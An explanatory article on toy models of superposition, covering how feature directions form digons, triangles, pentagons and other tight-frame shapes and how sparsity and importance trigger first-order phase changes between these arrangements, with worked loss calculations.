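# Phase changes in feature geometry in toy models of superposition

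## The toy model and why features share dimensions

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, and each list marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the input these points represent, such as whether a picture contains a dog's snout or a sentence is in French. They call these properties features. Often a feature corresponds to a direction in the space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of m dimensions can contain at most m directions at right angles to one another, yet networks appear to store far more features than that. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that aren't all at right angles.

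Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to show this in full. The feature directions settled into regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. When the statistics of the input changed, one shape could abruptly replace another, which the team called a phase change, borrowing the term from physics. Later work has used the same model to study when and why these changes happen. This matters to anyone who interprets a network through its feature directions, because a direction that represented a concept before a phase change may not represent it afterwards.

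### The model

The input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and each number is one feature. The experimenters generate the inputs, so they know what each feature is regardless of what happens inside the network, a certainty nobody has about a large language model.

Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density, p = 1 − S, is the probability that the feature is active. Elhage and colleagues made their features sparse because natural features seem to be sparse. For example, most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King.

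The network multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

The result h is the hidden layer, a list of only m numbers. Column Wᵢ is the feature direction of feature i. If feature 2 alone is active, with value 0.5, the hidden layer holds half of W₂ and nothing else. A readout then tries to rebuild the input:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so entry i of Wᵀh is the dot product of Wᵢ with the hidden layer h. The biases b are n adjustable constants, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. Reusing W for the readout makes clear which direction represents each feature. This readout would also recover the input perfectly if all the directions had length 1 and were at right angles to each other.

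Training adjusts W and b to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which sets how much errors in that feature count toward the loss. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) still describes this model, with squared error but without the importance weights, as the mainstream approach.

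Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the readout of a single feature into its parts:

xᵢ′ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ), with the sum running over all j other than i

The term ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ is the signal. The sum is the interference, the false signal that other active features cause because their directions overlap with Wᵢ.

An example with two features and one dimension illustrates this. Let W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions along a line. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so the output (0.8, 0) matches the input. The network also reproduces (0, 0.5) exactly. But (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0), with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A network that ignored the second feature, with W = [1, 0], would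 have a smaller error of 0.25 on that input. It would also have an error of 0.25 on (0, 0.5), where the first network has none. Which network is better overall depends on how often the two features are active together.

### Why a linear network cannot gain by sharing

Without the ReLU, the network is a linear map, and principal component analysis gives the best solution. The network keeps the first m principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary most, and discards the rest. For independent features that differ only in importance, this means keeping the m most important ones.

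Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis of linear networks to show what stands in the way of storing more. Up to constants, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², the second sum running over all pairs i ≠ j

In the first sum, the loss falls as the length of Wᵢ approaches 1, which "Toy Models of Superposition" calls the feature benefit. The second sum is the loss from interference. Because the overlap is squared, negative and positive overlaps of the same size add equally to the loss.

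With five equally important features in two dimensions, storing two at right angles and dropping three gives a loss of 3. Storing all five at full length reduces the first sum to zero, but five directions of length 1 in a plane have squared overlaps that add up to at least 7.5. That minimum comes from a general bound in the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and a regular pentagon attains it. Shrinking the pentagon until each squared length is 2/5 lowers the total loss to 3, and no arrangement goes lower. Sharing can therefore at best match the loss from dropping features. If two of the features are more important than the others, keeping those two gives a lower loss than sharing.

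The ReLU changes this because it treats positive and negative interference differently. Shi and colleagues calculate the effect for an opposite pair of features that are either on or off. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are. With a ReLU, the explained share is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a feature is on. This share approaches 1 as p shrinks.

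The need for a ReLU also depends on squared error, which penalises nonzero outputs for inactive features. Roe and Goldstein, in *alternative models of superposition*, removed the ReLU and scored only one target feature per input. Their linear network gave each of 100 features a direction in the plane, but identified only 31 of them correctly. A commenter who had tried similar losses replied that ignoring the inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy. That seems fair, but the result still suggests that the findings depend heavily on the choice of loss.

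### Benefit and interference when one feature is active

The ReLU network's loss can be split into terms by how many features are active at once. An input with k particular features active and the rest at zero has probability pᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ, so at high sparsity most inputs have either no active features or exactly one. Roe and Goldstein note that with five features at a density of 5%, exactly one feature is active about 20% of the time and two or more about 2% of the time.

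An empty input contributes only a penalty on positive biases. For inputs with one active feature at its full value of 1, Elhage and colleagues obtain

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)², again with i ≠ j in the second sum

The two sums are benefit and interference as before, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. If Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU outputs zero, which is the correct value for an inactive feature. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss on these inputs.

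Sharing dimensions causes errors when several features are active. Three directions of length 1 at 120° to one another overlap by −1/2, and the readout recovers any single feature exactly. But if all three features are active with equal values, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, no readout could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

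*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the difference between these two cases to show that, for independent and sufficiently sparse features, sharing always beats not sharing. If m features lie on m perpendicular directions, one more can be added opposite an existing one. This removes the error that came from dropping the new feature, which is proportional to p when p is small. It adds error only when both features in the pair are active, which has probability p². For values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a density of 5%, the paper's formulas give about 0.016 for the error removed and about 0.0008 for the error added.

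Positive interference needs a different remedy, a negative bias. In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the other two features by −0.81. A bias of −0.31 reduces the false signal from the neighbours to zero, but it also cuts the output for a fully active feature from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 again for a fully active feature and zero for its neighbours. But at half strength, the same feature now gives an output of 0.28 instead of 0.5. The best bias is therefore a compromise between reducing false signals and preserving true ones. Elhage and colleagues found a slight negative bias in their trained pentagons, with the lengths of the directions adjusted to compensate.

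Biases have a separate use for features that the network does not store. Such a feature has Wᵢ = 0, so its output is constant. The best constant is the feature's average value, so these features tend to have small positive biases.

### The Gram matrix and rotation

Substituting h = Wx into the readout gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The output depends on W only through the Gram matrix WᵀW, which has one row and one column for each feature. Entry (i, i) is the squared length of Wᵢ, which is near 1 for a stored feature and 0 for a dropped one. Entry (i, j) is the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ. For the opposite pair, the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it. If the network stored every feature without interference, the matrix would be the identity, but this is impossible when n exceeds m because the directions Wᵢ are m-dimensional.

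Now rotate the whole hidden space, replacing W with OW, where O is a rotation matrix and so OᵀO is the identity. Then

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

Rotating all the feature directions together preserves their lengths and overlaps, and therefore the outputs and the loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses this symmetry in its analysis. Two training runs may end in pentagons turned at different angles, and the two networks will still behave identically. The individual coordinates of the hidden layer mean nothing by themselves, so "arrangement" here means the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, which the Gram matrix contains and which rotation doesn't change.

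### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues opened their paper with five features of differing importance in a hidden layer of two dimensions. They changed only the sparsity.

When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, as a linear network would. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines, and dropped the least important. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

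The two parts of the loss explain this sequence. In the two pairs, every overlap is zero or negative, so an input with one active feature causes no error in the four stored features. Adding a fifth feature would create a positive overlap, because every direction in the plane lies within 45° of one of the four.

That positive overlap is still worth accepting on inputs with a single active feature. Chen and colleagues derived the exact loss for such inputs when features are equally important. By their figures, the errors on all five features of a pentagon add up to about a quarter of the loss from dropping one feature. The pentagon's drawback appears when features are active together, because each feature then interferes with all four others, whereas in the pairs it interferes only with its partner. Two or more of the five features are active on 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity and on 8% at 90%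 sparsity.

The pattern also appears with more features. With 20 features in five dimensions and with 80 in 20, Elhage and colleagues saw superposition begin among the less important features, at first in opposite pairs, and spread to the more important ones as sparsity rose. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test with newer code. Superposition never appeared when there were as many dimensions as features. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features were in superposition at a sparsity of 0.3. With four or eight times as many, the change came at a sparsity near 0.6.

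### What "phase change" means

Three snapshots cannot show whether the pairs turn into a pentagon gradually or all at once. Finding out requires comparing the losses of the competing arrangements as sparsity or another setting varies.

Call the setting a, and let L(a) be the lowest loss that any weights can reach at that setting. In a first-order phase change, the loss curves of two distinct arrangements cross. Each arrangement is best on one side of the crossing, so the best weights jump there. L(a) is continuous at the crossing because both arrangements are equally good there, but it has a kink. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) define the order of a transition as the order of the lowest-order derivative of L(a) that is discontinuous, and they prove that the lowest loss never jumps in networks of finite depth.

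In a continuous phase change, the measured quantity does not jump, but its behaviour changes at a threshold. Guo and colleagues found an example in models with 10,000 features. As they widened the hidden layer, the fraction of features stored rose steadily until it reached 1, then stayed there.

The comparison with physics is closest for first-order transitions. Water boils where the free energies of liquid and vapour cross, and Ziyin and Ueda show that the lowest loss corresponds to a free energy at zero temperature. A sharp transition in matter requires an enormous number of particles, because thermal fluctuations blur it in a small system. But finding the lowest loss involves no fluctuations, so the kink is exact even with two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues say that they use "phase change" for any discontinuous change, not in the technical sense that requires an infinitely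 large system. The continuous transition of Guo and colleagues is strictly sharp only in that limit, because width grows in whole dimensions.

During training, a network can remain in an arrangement that is no longer the best one, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional hidden layers so hard to optimise that they trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. A single trained network is therefore weak evidence about which arrangement is best. A sudden change during training also does not show that the best arrangement has switched, because the data, and so the loss of each arrangement, may have stayed the same.

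## The shapes that features settle into

With two hidden dimensions, a drawing is enough to tell a pentagon from two opposite pairs. With 30 dimensions it isn't, so Elhage and colleagues gave each feature a number, the share of a dimension that it has to itself. They call this number feature dimensionality and define it as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator is the squared length of Wᵢ. The denominator measures how crowded the direction of Wᵢ is, as the sum of every feature vector's squared overlap with it. If every other feature is at right angles to feature i, only its own term remains and Dᵢ = 1. A feature that the network does not store has Dᵢ = 0.

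For directions of length 1, the calculation is short:

- In a digon, the opposite pair of the previous section, the partner's overlap is −1, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In an equilateral triangle, both other features overlap by −1/2, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a regular pentagon, two features overlap by 0.31 and two by −0.81. The four squares add up to 1.5, so Dᵢ = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

The triangle's three values add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and so do the pentagon's five. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and proves that its sum never exceeds the number of hidden dimensions. It also shows that if the features are independent and have equal variance, Dᵢ is the squared correlation between xᵢ and entry i of WᵀWx, the readout before the bias and the ReLU. In a digon, a linear readout can explain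 half of each feature's variance, so Dᵢ is 1/2, although a ReLU readout recovers sparse features almost perfectly. A low Dᵢ therefore means that other features overlap with the feature's direction, but the network may still recover the feature well.

### Four hundred equal features

To see which shapes training produces in a larger space, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. Within each network, the features were independent, equally important and equally sparse. The sum of the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖² is roughly the number of stored features, and dividing 30 by that sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature.

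The number of hidden dimensions per stored feature fell as sparsity rose, but it plateaued at 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2, where the networks stored about 60 features in 30 digons. Doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of stored features. Adding more input features made no difference, as long as they far outnumbered the dimensions.

The Dᵢ values of individual features clustered at a few fractions, a pattern the average hides. Each fraction corresponds to a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the tips of the feature vectors.

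| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ | Overlaps with the other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Digon | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31, −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.33, 0.14, −0.33, −0.80 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face turned by 45°. The overlaps in the table are for an antiprism as tall as the cube.

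Dropped features formed another cluster, at 0. No cluster formed at 1, although the average stayed there. Elhage and colleagues attribute the missing cluster to the dense features in that range. When features are dense and equal, storing single features has no advantage over storing mixtures of them, so the network's 30 perpendicular directions need not line up with any feature.

Features in superposition can be arranged in many ways. Elhage and colleagues compare these arrangements to the different crystal structures of ice, which are separate phases although all are solid water.

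The digon, triangle and tetrahedron are simplices, shapes with one more corner than they have dimensions. Every simplex comes from flattening n perpendicular axes, one for each feature, along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so that the n tips land in n − 1 dimensions. For sparse features of equal importance, Elhage and colleagues consider this the best single direction to lose, because it corresponds to inputs in which every feature is equally active, and these almost never occur.

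In a simplex all overlaps are negative, which adds no loss when only one feature is active. But in m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have overlaps that are all zero or negative, and only m digons reach that limit. A network that stores more than two features per dimension must therefore have some positive overlaps, and suppressing them adds loss. This probably explains why the ratio stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity.

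### Charges on a sphere

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of arranging electric charges on a sphere to minimise their repulsion. Two charges sit at opposite poles, three form an equilateral triangle, four form a tetrahedron and eight form a square antiprism.

The likeness has a basis in the loss. Suppose that every stored feature has a direction of length 1, that all biases are zero, and that one feature is active at its full value. For a fixed number of stored features, the benefit term is then constant, and only the interference varies:

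Σ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², with i ≠ j

Minimising this sum means placing points far apart on a sphere in m dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this a generalised Thomson problem with a slightly unusual energy function.

Features form an antiprism rather than a cube because of the ReLU in that function. Both shapes have eight corners in three dimensions, a Dᵢ of 3/8 at every corner and the same sum of squared overlaps. But with the ReLU, only positive overlaps cause errors. Their squares add up to 0.33 for each corner of the cube and 0.26 for each corner of the antiprism.

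The analogy to electric charges is also limited, because charges repel each other at any distance, whereas two feature directions stop interfering in this sum once they are at least 90° apart. Digons, triangles and tetrahedra all have zero energy, so their energy doesn't determine which is best. That depends on inputs with several active features and on how many features are worth storing.

Five charges on a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, with three corners on the equator and one at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found three features with a dimensionality of 2/3 and two with 1/2, the values for a separate triangle and digon. They found no cluster at 3/5, the dimensionality each feature would have if all five corners were equivalent.

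The values differ because the polar axis is perpendicular to the plane of the equator, so the features on the axis do not overlap with those in the plane. Mathematicians call a combination of shapes in perpendicular subspaces a tegum product. A pentagonal bipyramid is the tegum product of a pentagon and a digon, with five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2. An octahedron is the tegum product of three digons, so all six of its features are at 1/2. Elhage and colleagues found such factors in 30 dimensions by drawing a graph with a node for each feature and a line between any two features that were not perpendicular. Each separate piece of the graph was one factor.

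Small separate shapes limit how many features can interfere with one another. A feature in a digon interferes only with its partner, which is active on 5% of inputs if the feature density is 5%. If 60 features in 30 dimensions all overlapped, at least one of the other 59 would be active on 95% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues suggest that many simultaneous interferences could greatly increase the model's loss. This may be why a 30-dimensional layer contains shapes of one, two and three dimensions.

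### Why the fractions are so simple

Elhage and colleagues found the fractions by experiment. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the condition that the network uses its full capacity, so that the Dᵢ add up to m.

Their main tool is the frame operator, F = WWᵀ. Unlike the Gram matrix WᵀW, it has one row and one column for each hidden dimension. Relabelling the features reorders the Gram matrix but leaves F unchanged. For any direction u of length 1,

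uᵀFu = Σⱼ (u·Wⱼ)²

so F records how crowded every direction of the hidden space is. The feature dimensionality becomes

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / (ŴᵢᵀFŴᵢ)

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in the horizontal plane, while heads and tails form a digon on the vertical axis. F stretches every vector in the plane by a factor of 3/2 and every vector on the axis by a factor of 2. A vector that a matrix stretches without turning is an eigenvector, and the stretch factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue form an eigenspace, so the plane and the axis are the two eigenspaces of F. Each feature's dimensionality is the reciprocal of its eigenspace's eigenvalue, which is 2/3 in the plane and 1/2 on the axis.

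The paper's central theorem generalises this example. If the Dᵢ add up to m, then every feature direction lies within a single eigenspace of F. The proof compares Dᵢ with the leverage ℓᵢ = WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ. The leverages add up to m for any W whose directions span the hidden space. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ, and the two are equal only if Wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. If the Dᵢ also add up to m, no Dᵢ can be smaller than its ℓᵢ, so every Wᵢ must be an eigenvector.

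Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so features in one cannot interfere with features in another. The features within an eigenspace form a tight frame, a set of directions that covers every direction of its subspace equally. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives a practical reason to want tight frames. You can reconstruct a vector by multiplying each direction in the frame by its overlap with the vector, adding up the results and dividing by a constant, which is 3/2 for the triangle.

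If p directions of length 1 form a tight frame in d dimensions, the eigenvalue is p/d and each feature has Dᵢ = d/p. This formula gives every fraction in the table. For example, three features in two dimensions each have Dᵢ = 2/3, and eight features in three dimensions each have Dᵢ = 3/8.

Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022 that a matrix uses its full capacity only if its features fall into perpendicular blocks of this kind. Ivanov and colleagues restated the structure in terms of eigenspaces and checked it in a much larger set of 3,200 trained networks, each with 1,024 equal features. The networks covered 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99, with two random seeds for each combination.

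Across the sweep, the Dᵢ added up to approximately m. The theory also predicts that, within an eigenspace, Dᵢ equals the squared length of the feature direction divided by the eigenvalue. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on all 3.3 million features in the sweep. The prediction held better at low sparsity than at high sparsity, where some feature directions had components in several eigenspaces.

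### Nearly full capacity

The theorem assumes full capacity and does not explain why training should lead to it. Ivanov and colleagues show that, with equal sparsity, tight frames are fixed points at which training no longer moves features between eigenspaces. But a network can have fixed points that training never reaches from a random start. They verified the full-capacity assumption only in toy models, and only approximately.

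The approximation matters because a network at nearly full capacity can still contain some features that fit no shape. With the eigenvalues 3/2 and 2 from the example of the games, a feature direction with half its squared length in each eigenspace would belong to neither shape, yet its Dᵢ would be only 2% below its leverage, the maximum possible value of Dᵢ. With eigenvalues further apart, such as 1 and 5/2, the shortfall would be 18%. Ivanov and colleagues derive a general bound on how common such features can be. For instance, if a network uses 98% of its capacity, the features with a shortfall of 20% or more hold at most 10% of the total leverage.

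Random directions can also use nearly all of the capacity. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so 1,024 of them use about 1,024/(1,023 + m) of the capacity. That is 99% in 16 dimensions, the smallest width in the sweep, and 67% in 512, the largest. High capacity use is therefore weak evidence that training has organised the features of a narrow network, but much better evidence for a wide one.

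Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same problem with a related measure. They calculated how much interference remains under the best linear readout and compared it with the theoretical minimum. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, while 40 published weight matrices, most of them from tools that extract feature directions from language models, were between 0.6% and 20% above it. These results show that near-optimal geometry need not be learned. They do not test the theorem directly, because the measure depends on how evenly leverage is distributed, not on the sum of the Dᵢ.

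Features that use exactly the full capacity of their space can usually still form more than one shape. For example, three unit vectors pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle and two perpendicular unit vectors in the same plane together form a tight frame. Each of the five features has a dimensionality of 2/5, just as in a pentagon. The cube and the square antiprism are another pair of different shapes whose features have the same dimensionality.

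Ivanov and colleagues note that only simplices avoid this ambiguity. If d + 1 directions of equal length form a tight frame in d dimensions, they must form a simplex, except that some directions may be reversed. Reversing a direction leaves F and every Dᵢ unchanged but turns negative overlaps into positive ones. The paper's full criterion rules out such reversals by requiring the directions to add up to zero. For other shapes, Ivanov and colleagues compare the eigenspaces of the Gram matrix with those of known symmetrical patterns called association schemes.

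The theorem also does not explain why the shapes are small. Thirty digons of equal length in 30 dimensions give F an eigenvalue of 2 in every direction, so the whole layer is one eigenspace and all 60 features belong to one tight frame. F can be the same for an arrangement in which all 60 features overlap, so the preference for digons has to come from the loss.

### A loss that favours one large block

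Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to their toy model. Real features are also unlikely to be equal, and making just one of five features rare enough replaces a pentagon with two digons.

The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues gives some support to this doubt. Their network does not rebuild its input. It computes a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², in which vᵢ acts as the importance of feature i. To do so, it squares each entry of the hidden layer Wx, adds up the squares and adds a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error with the best bias is

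(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², the second sum running over all pairs i ≠ j

k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, and it grows as features become sparser. When k = 3 and every vᵢ is 1, the formula is twice the loss of the linear network in the previous section. In that network, sharing dimensions could at best match dropping features. When k is above 3, the formula gives more weight to the benefit of storing features than to the interference, so sharing lowers the loss. If features are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform over a range centred on zero, k is 9/(5p), so sharing helps whenever p is below 0.6.

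In both models, features share dimensions when they are sparse enough, but the arrangements differ. Elhage and colleagues often found many small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large block. The network drops each remaining feature or gives it a dimension of its own.

Six equally important features in three dimensions show how the losses differ. The features could form three digons on perpendicular axes, or they could lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, so that every feature overlaps with the other five by 0.45 or −0.45. For directions of length 1, the squared overlaps add up to 6 in both arrangements, which is the minimum, so the quadratic loss is the same. With a ReLU readout, the digons have a lower loss when one feature is active, because they have no positive overlaps. The icosahedral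 arrangement always has some, since at most four directions in three dimensions can all have negative overlaps with one another.

Scherlis and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the lengths of the directions. In a single block, Dᵢ is ‖Wᵢ‖² divided by the same eigenvalue for every feature, so a feature's share of capacity fixes its relative length. This doesn't raise the quadratic model's loss, which is lowest when Dᵢ and ‖Wᵢ‖² are proportional. The ReLU model may need lengths to vary more freely. For example, the best length for a direction is greater in a pentagon than in a digon. Separate blocks let each shape have its own scale, although the capacities within each block must then add up to a whole number of dimensions.

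The difference also appeared when Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with six features and varied the importance of one. In their own model, at high sparsity, that feature's dimensionality rose steadily from 0 to 1. In the ReLU model, it stayed near 1/2 over a large region, which they attribute to digons. Their model behaved in much the same way when they replaced squaring with a ReLU or a GeLU (a smoothed ReLU), so the choice of activation function doesn't fully account for the contrast. The task probably matters too, since their model only has to get a total right while the ReLU model has to recover every feature separately.

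A network is easier to interpret when its blocks are small, because some rotation of the hidden space then gives coordinates that each respond to only a few features. In a large block, each coordinate responds to many features under any rotation.

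## How sparsity and importance switch the arrangement

Equal features in a large space form digons, triangles and other small shapes. The shape with the lowest loss depends on how often the features are active and how much each one matters. The smallest network in which either of two arrangements can have the lowest loss has two features and one hidden dimension, and you can work out its losses by hand.

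### Two features in one dimension

Feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I. Both have density p and are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active. Elhage and colleagues considered three ways to use the single dimension. W = [1, 0] drops feature 2, W = [0, 1] drops feature 1, and W = [1, −1] stores both as a digon.

If the network drops feature 2, it reproduces feature 1 exactly and outputs the average value of feature 2, p/2. The loss is then the variance of feature 2 times its importance:

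L(drop) = I (p/3 − p²/4)

A digon with zero biases makes errors only when both features are active. Both outputs are then wrong by the smaller of the two values, as when the input (0.8, 0.5) gave (0.3, 0). The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

L(digon) = (1 + I) p²/6

For I up to 1, the digon has the lower loss when

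p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For I above 1, feature 1 is the cheaper one to drop, at a loss of p/3 − p²/4, and the condition becomes

p < 4/(5 + 2I)

At equal importance, both formulas give a threshold density of 4/7, or a sparsity of about 43%. The threshold density falls to 0.44 if one feature is twice as important as the other, and to 0.16 if it is ten times as important. With equal importance and a density of 0.1, which is below the threshold, the digon is better, with a loss of 0.003 compared with 0.031 for dropping a feature. At a density of 0.8, which is above the threshold, dropping a feature is better, with a loss of 0.107 compared with 0.213 for the digon.

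The threshold also depends on the values that active features take and on the constant output for a dropped feature. Shi and colleagues find a threshold of 1/2 for two equal features that are either on or off, with an output of zero for the dropped one. They note that predicting the average instead of zero would improve the baseline. Similar calculations give the other three rows of this table.

| Value of an active feature | Output for a dropped feature | The digon has the lower loss when |
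|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Zero | p < 1/2 |
| Always 1 | Average value | p < 1/3 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Zero | p < 1 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Average value | p < 4/7 |

Uniform values favour the digon because the smaller of two active values is often close to zero, which makes the error small.

### Why the crossing is first-order

Suppose that feature 2 is half as important as feature 1, so that the threshold density is 4/9. At that density, both arrangements have a loss of 0.049, but the digon's loss rises with density at a rate of 0.22, while the loss from dropping feature 2 rises at a rate of only 0.06. The slope of the lower loss therefore drops abruptly at the threshold, as in a first-order change, and the better of the two arrangements switches directly from [1, −1] to [1, 0]. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the same kind of crossing in their closed-form losses.

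They also tested the prediction by training networks on a grid of settings, with the relative importance of feature 2 ranging from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Neighbouring points on the diagram therefore come from separate networks, each trained from scratch.

The diagram from trained networks had the same three regions as the theoretical one. The network kept only the more important feature when features were dense, and stored both when they were sparse enough. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) repeated the experiment in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using relative importances from 0.1 to 3 and keeping the best of ten networks at each point. They again found a clear phase change.

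### Solutions between the candidates

Shi and colleagues caution that the theoretical diagram compares only selected candidates, while the trained diagram shows where training ended. Neither comes from a search over all possible weights. Tom McGrath of DeepMind made such a search possible for two features in one dimension by leaving out the biases and deriving the exact average loss for any pair of weights. His comment was published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

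The lowest point was often near one of the candidates but not exactly on it. In part of the diagram, it moved smoothly as sparsity changed. McGrath used this to explain a blurry patch in the trained diagram around the triple point, where the three regions meet. In the calculation above, that point is at I = 1 and p = 4/7.

McGrath also found a solution that was not on the list. When features are dense and both are important, the best weights without biases are close to [0.71, 0.71]. The network stores the sum of the two features and cannot tell them apart, so he called this the "confused feature" regime. The change between this solution and the digon did appear to be discontinuous. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, presented the exact loss landscape for two equally important features without biases and also found a first-order transition.

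At equal importance, the confused solution outputs the average of x₁ and x₂ for both features, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. This equals the loss from dropping one feature and using the best bias in its place, so the losses of the digon and the confused solution also cross at a density of 4/7. If the digon's two vectors can lengthen to their best common length, the crossing moves slightly, to a density of about 0.58.

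Biases make a bigger difference. Take W = [0.71, −0.71] and set both biases to p/2. Without the ReLU, this network would again have a loss of exactly p/3 − p²/4. The ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero, which brings them closer to the true values because those are never negative. At every density below 1, this shortened pair therefore has a lower loss than a network that drops a feature. When two features are equally important, the best network with biases never drops either of them. The threshold of 4/7 applies to a full-length digon with zero biases, but a trained network can avoid the jump by shortening the pair and raising the biases. This is probably another reason for the blur near the triple point.

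### Three features in two dimensions

With a second hidden dimension, an important feature can have its own dimension while the others share one. Elhage and colleagues gave two features an importance of 1, varied the importance I of a third, and compared four candidate arrangements. Because the two dimensions are perpendicular, the losses follow from the formulas above.

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
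| Extra feature dropped, the others in separate dimensions | I (p/3 − p²/4) |
| One of the others dropped, the remaining two in separate dimensions | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Extra feature in a digon with one of the others | (1 + I) p²/6 |
| The two others in a digon, extra feature in its own dimension | p²/3 |

If the extra feature is less important than the others, the model either drops it or puts it in a digon, and the density threshold is again 4I/(2 + 5I). If it is more important, it gets its own dimension either way. The density then determines only whether the model puts the other two features in one dimension or drops one of them, and the threshold is 4/7 for any I above 1.

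Importance alone can also switch the arrangement. At low density, as the extra feature's importance I passes 1, the feature moves from a digon to its own dimension, and its feature dimensionality jumps from 1/2 to 1. Below this threshold it can pair with either of the other two features, but above it those two share a dimension with each other.

Elhage and colleagues left the triangle out of this comparison, although they suggest elsewhere that it is the natural optimum for three equal features. At low density, a triangle with directions of length 1 has a loss of about 3p²/8, slightly higher than the p²/3 for a digon plus a single feature. All three pairs of features interfere in the triangle, but only one pair does in the other arrangement. Leaving out the triangle therefore doesn't change the sparse part of the theoretical diagram.

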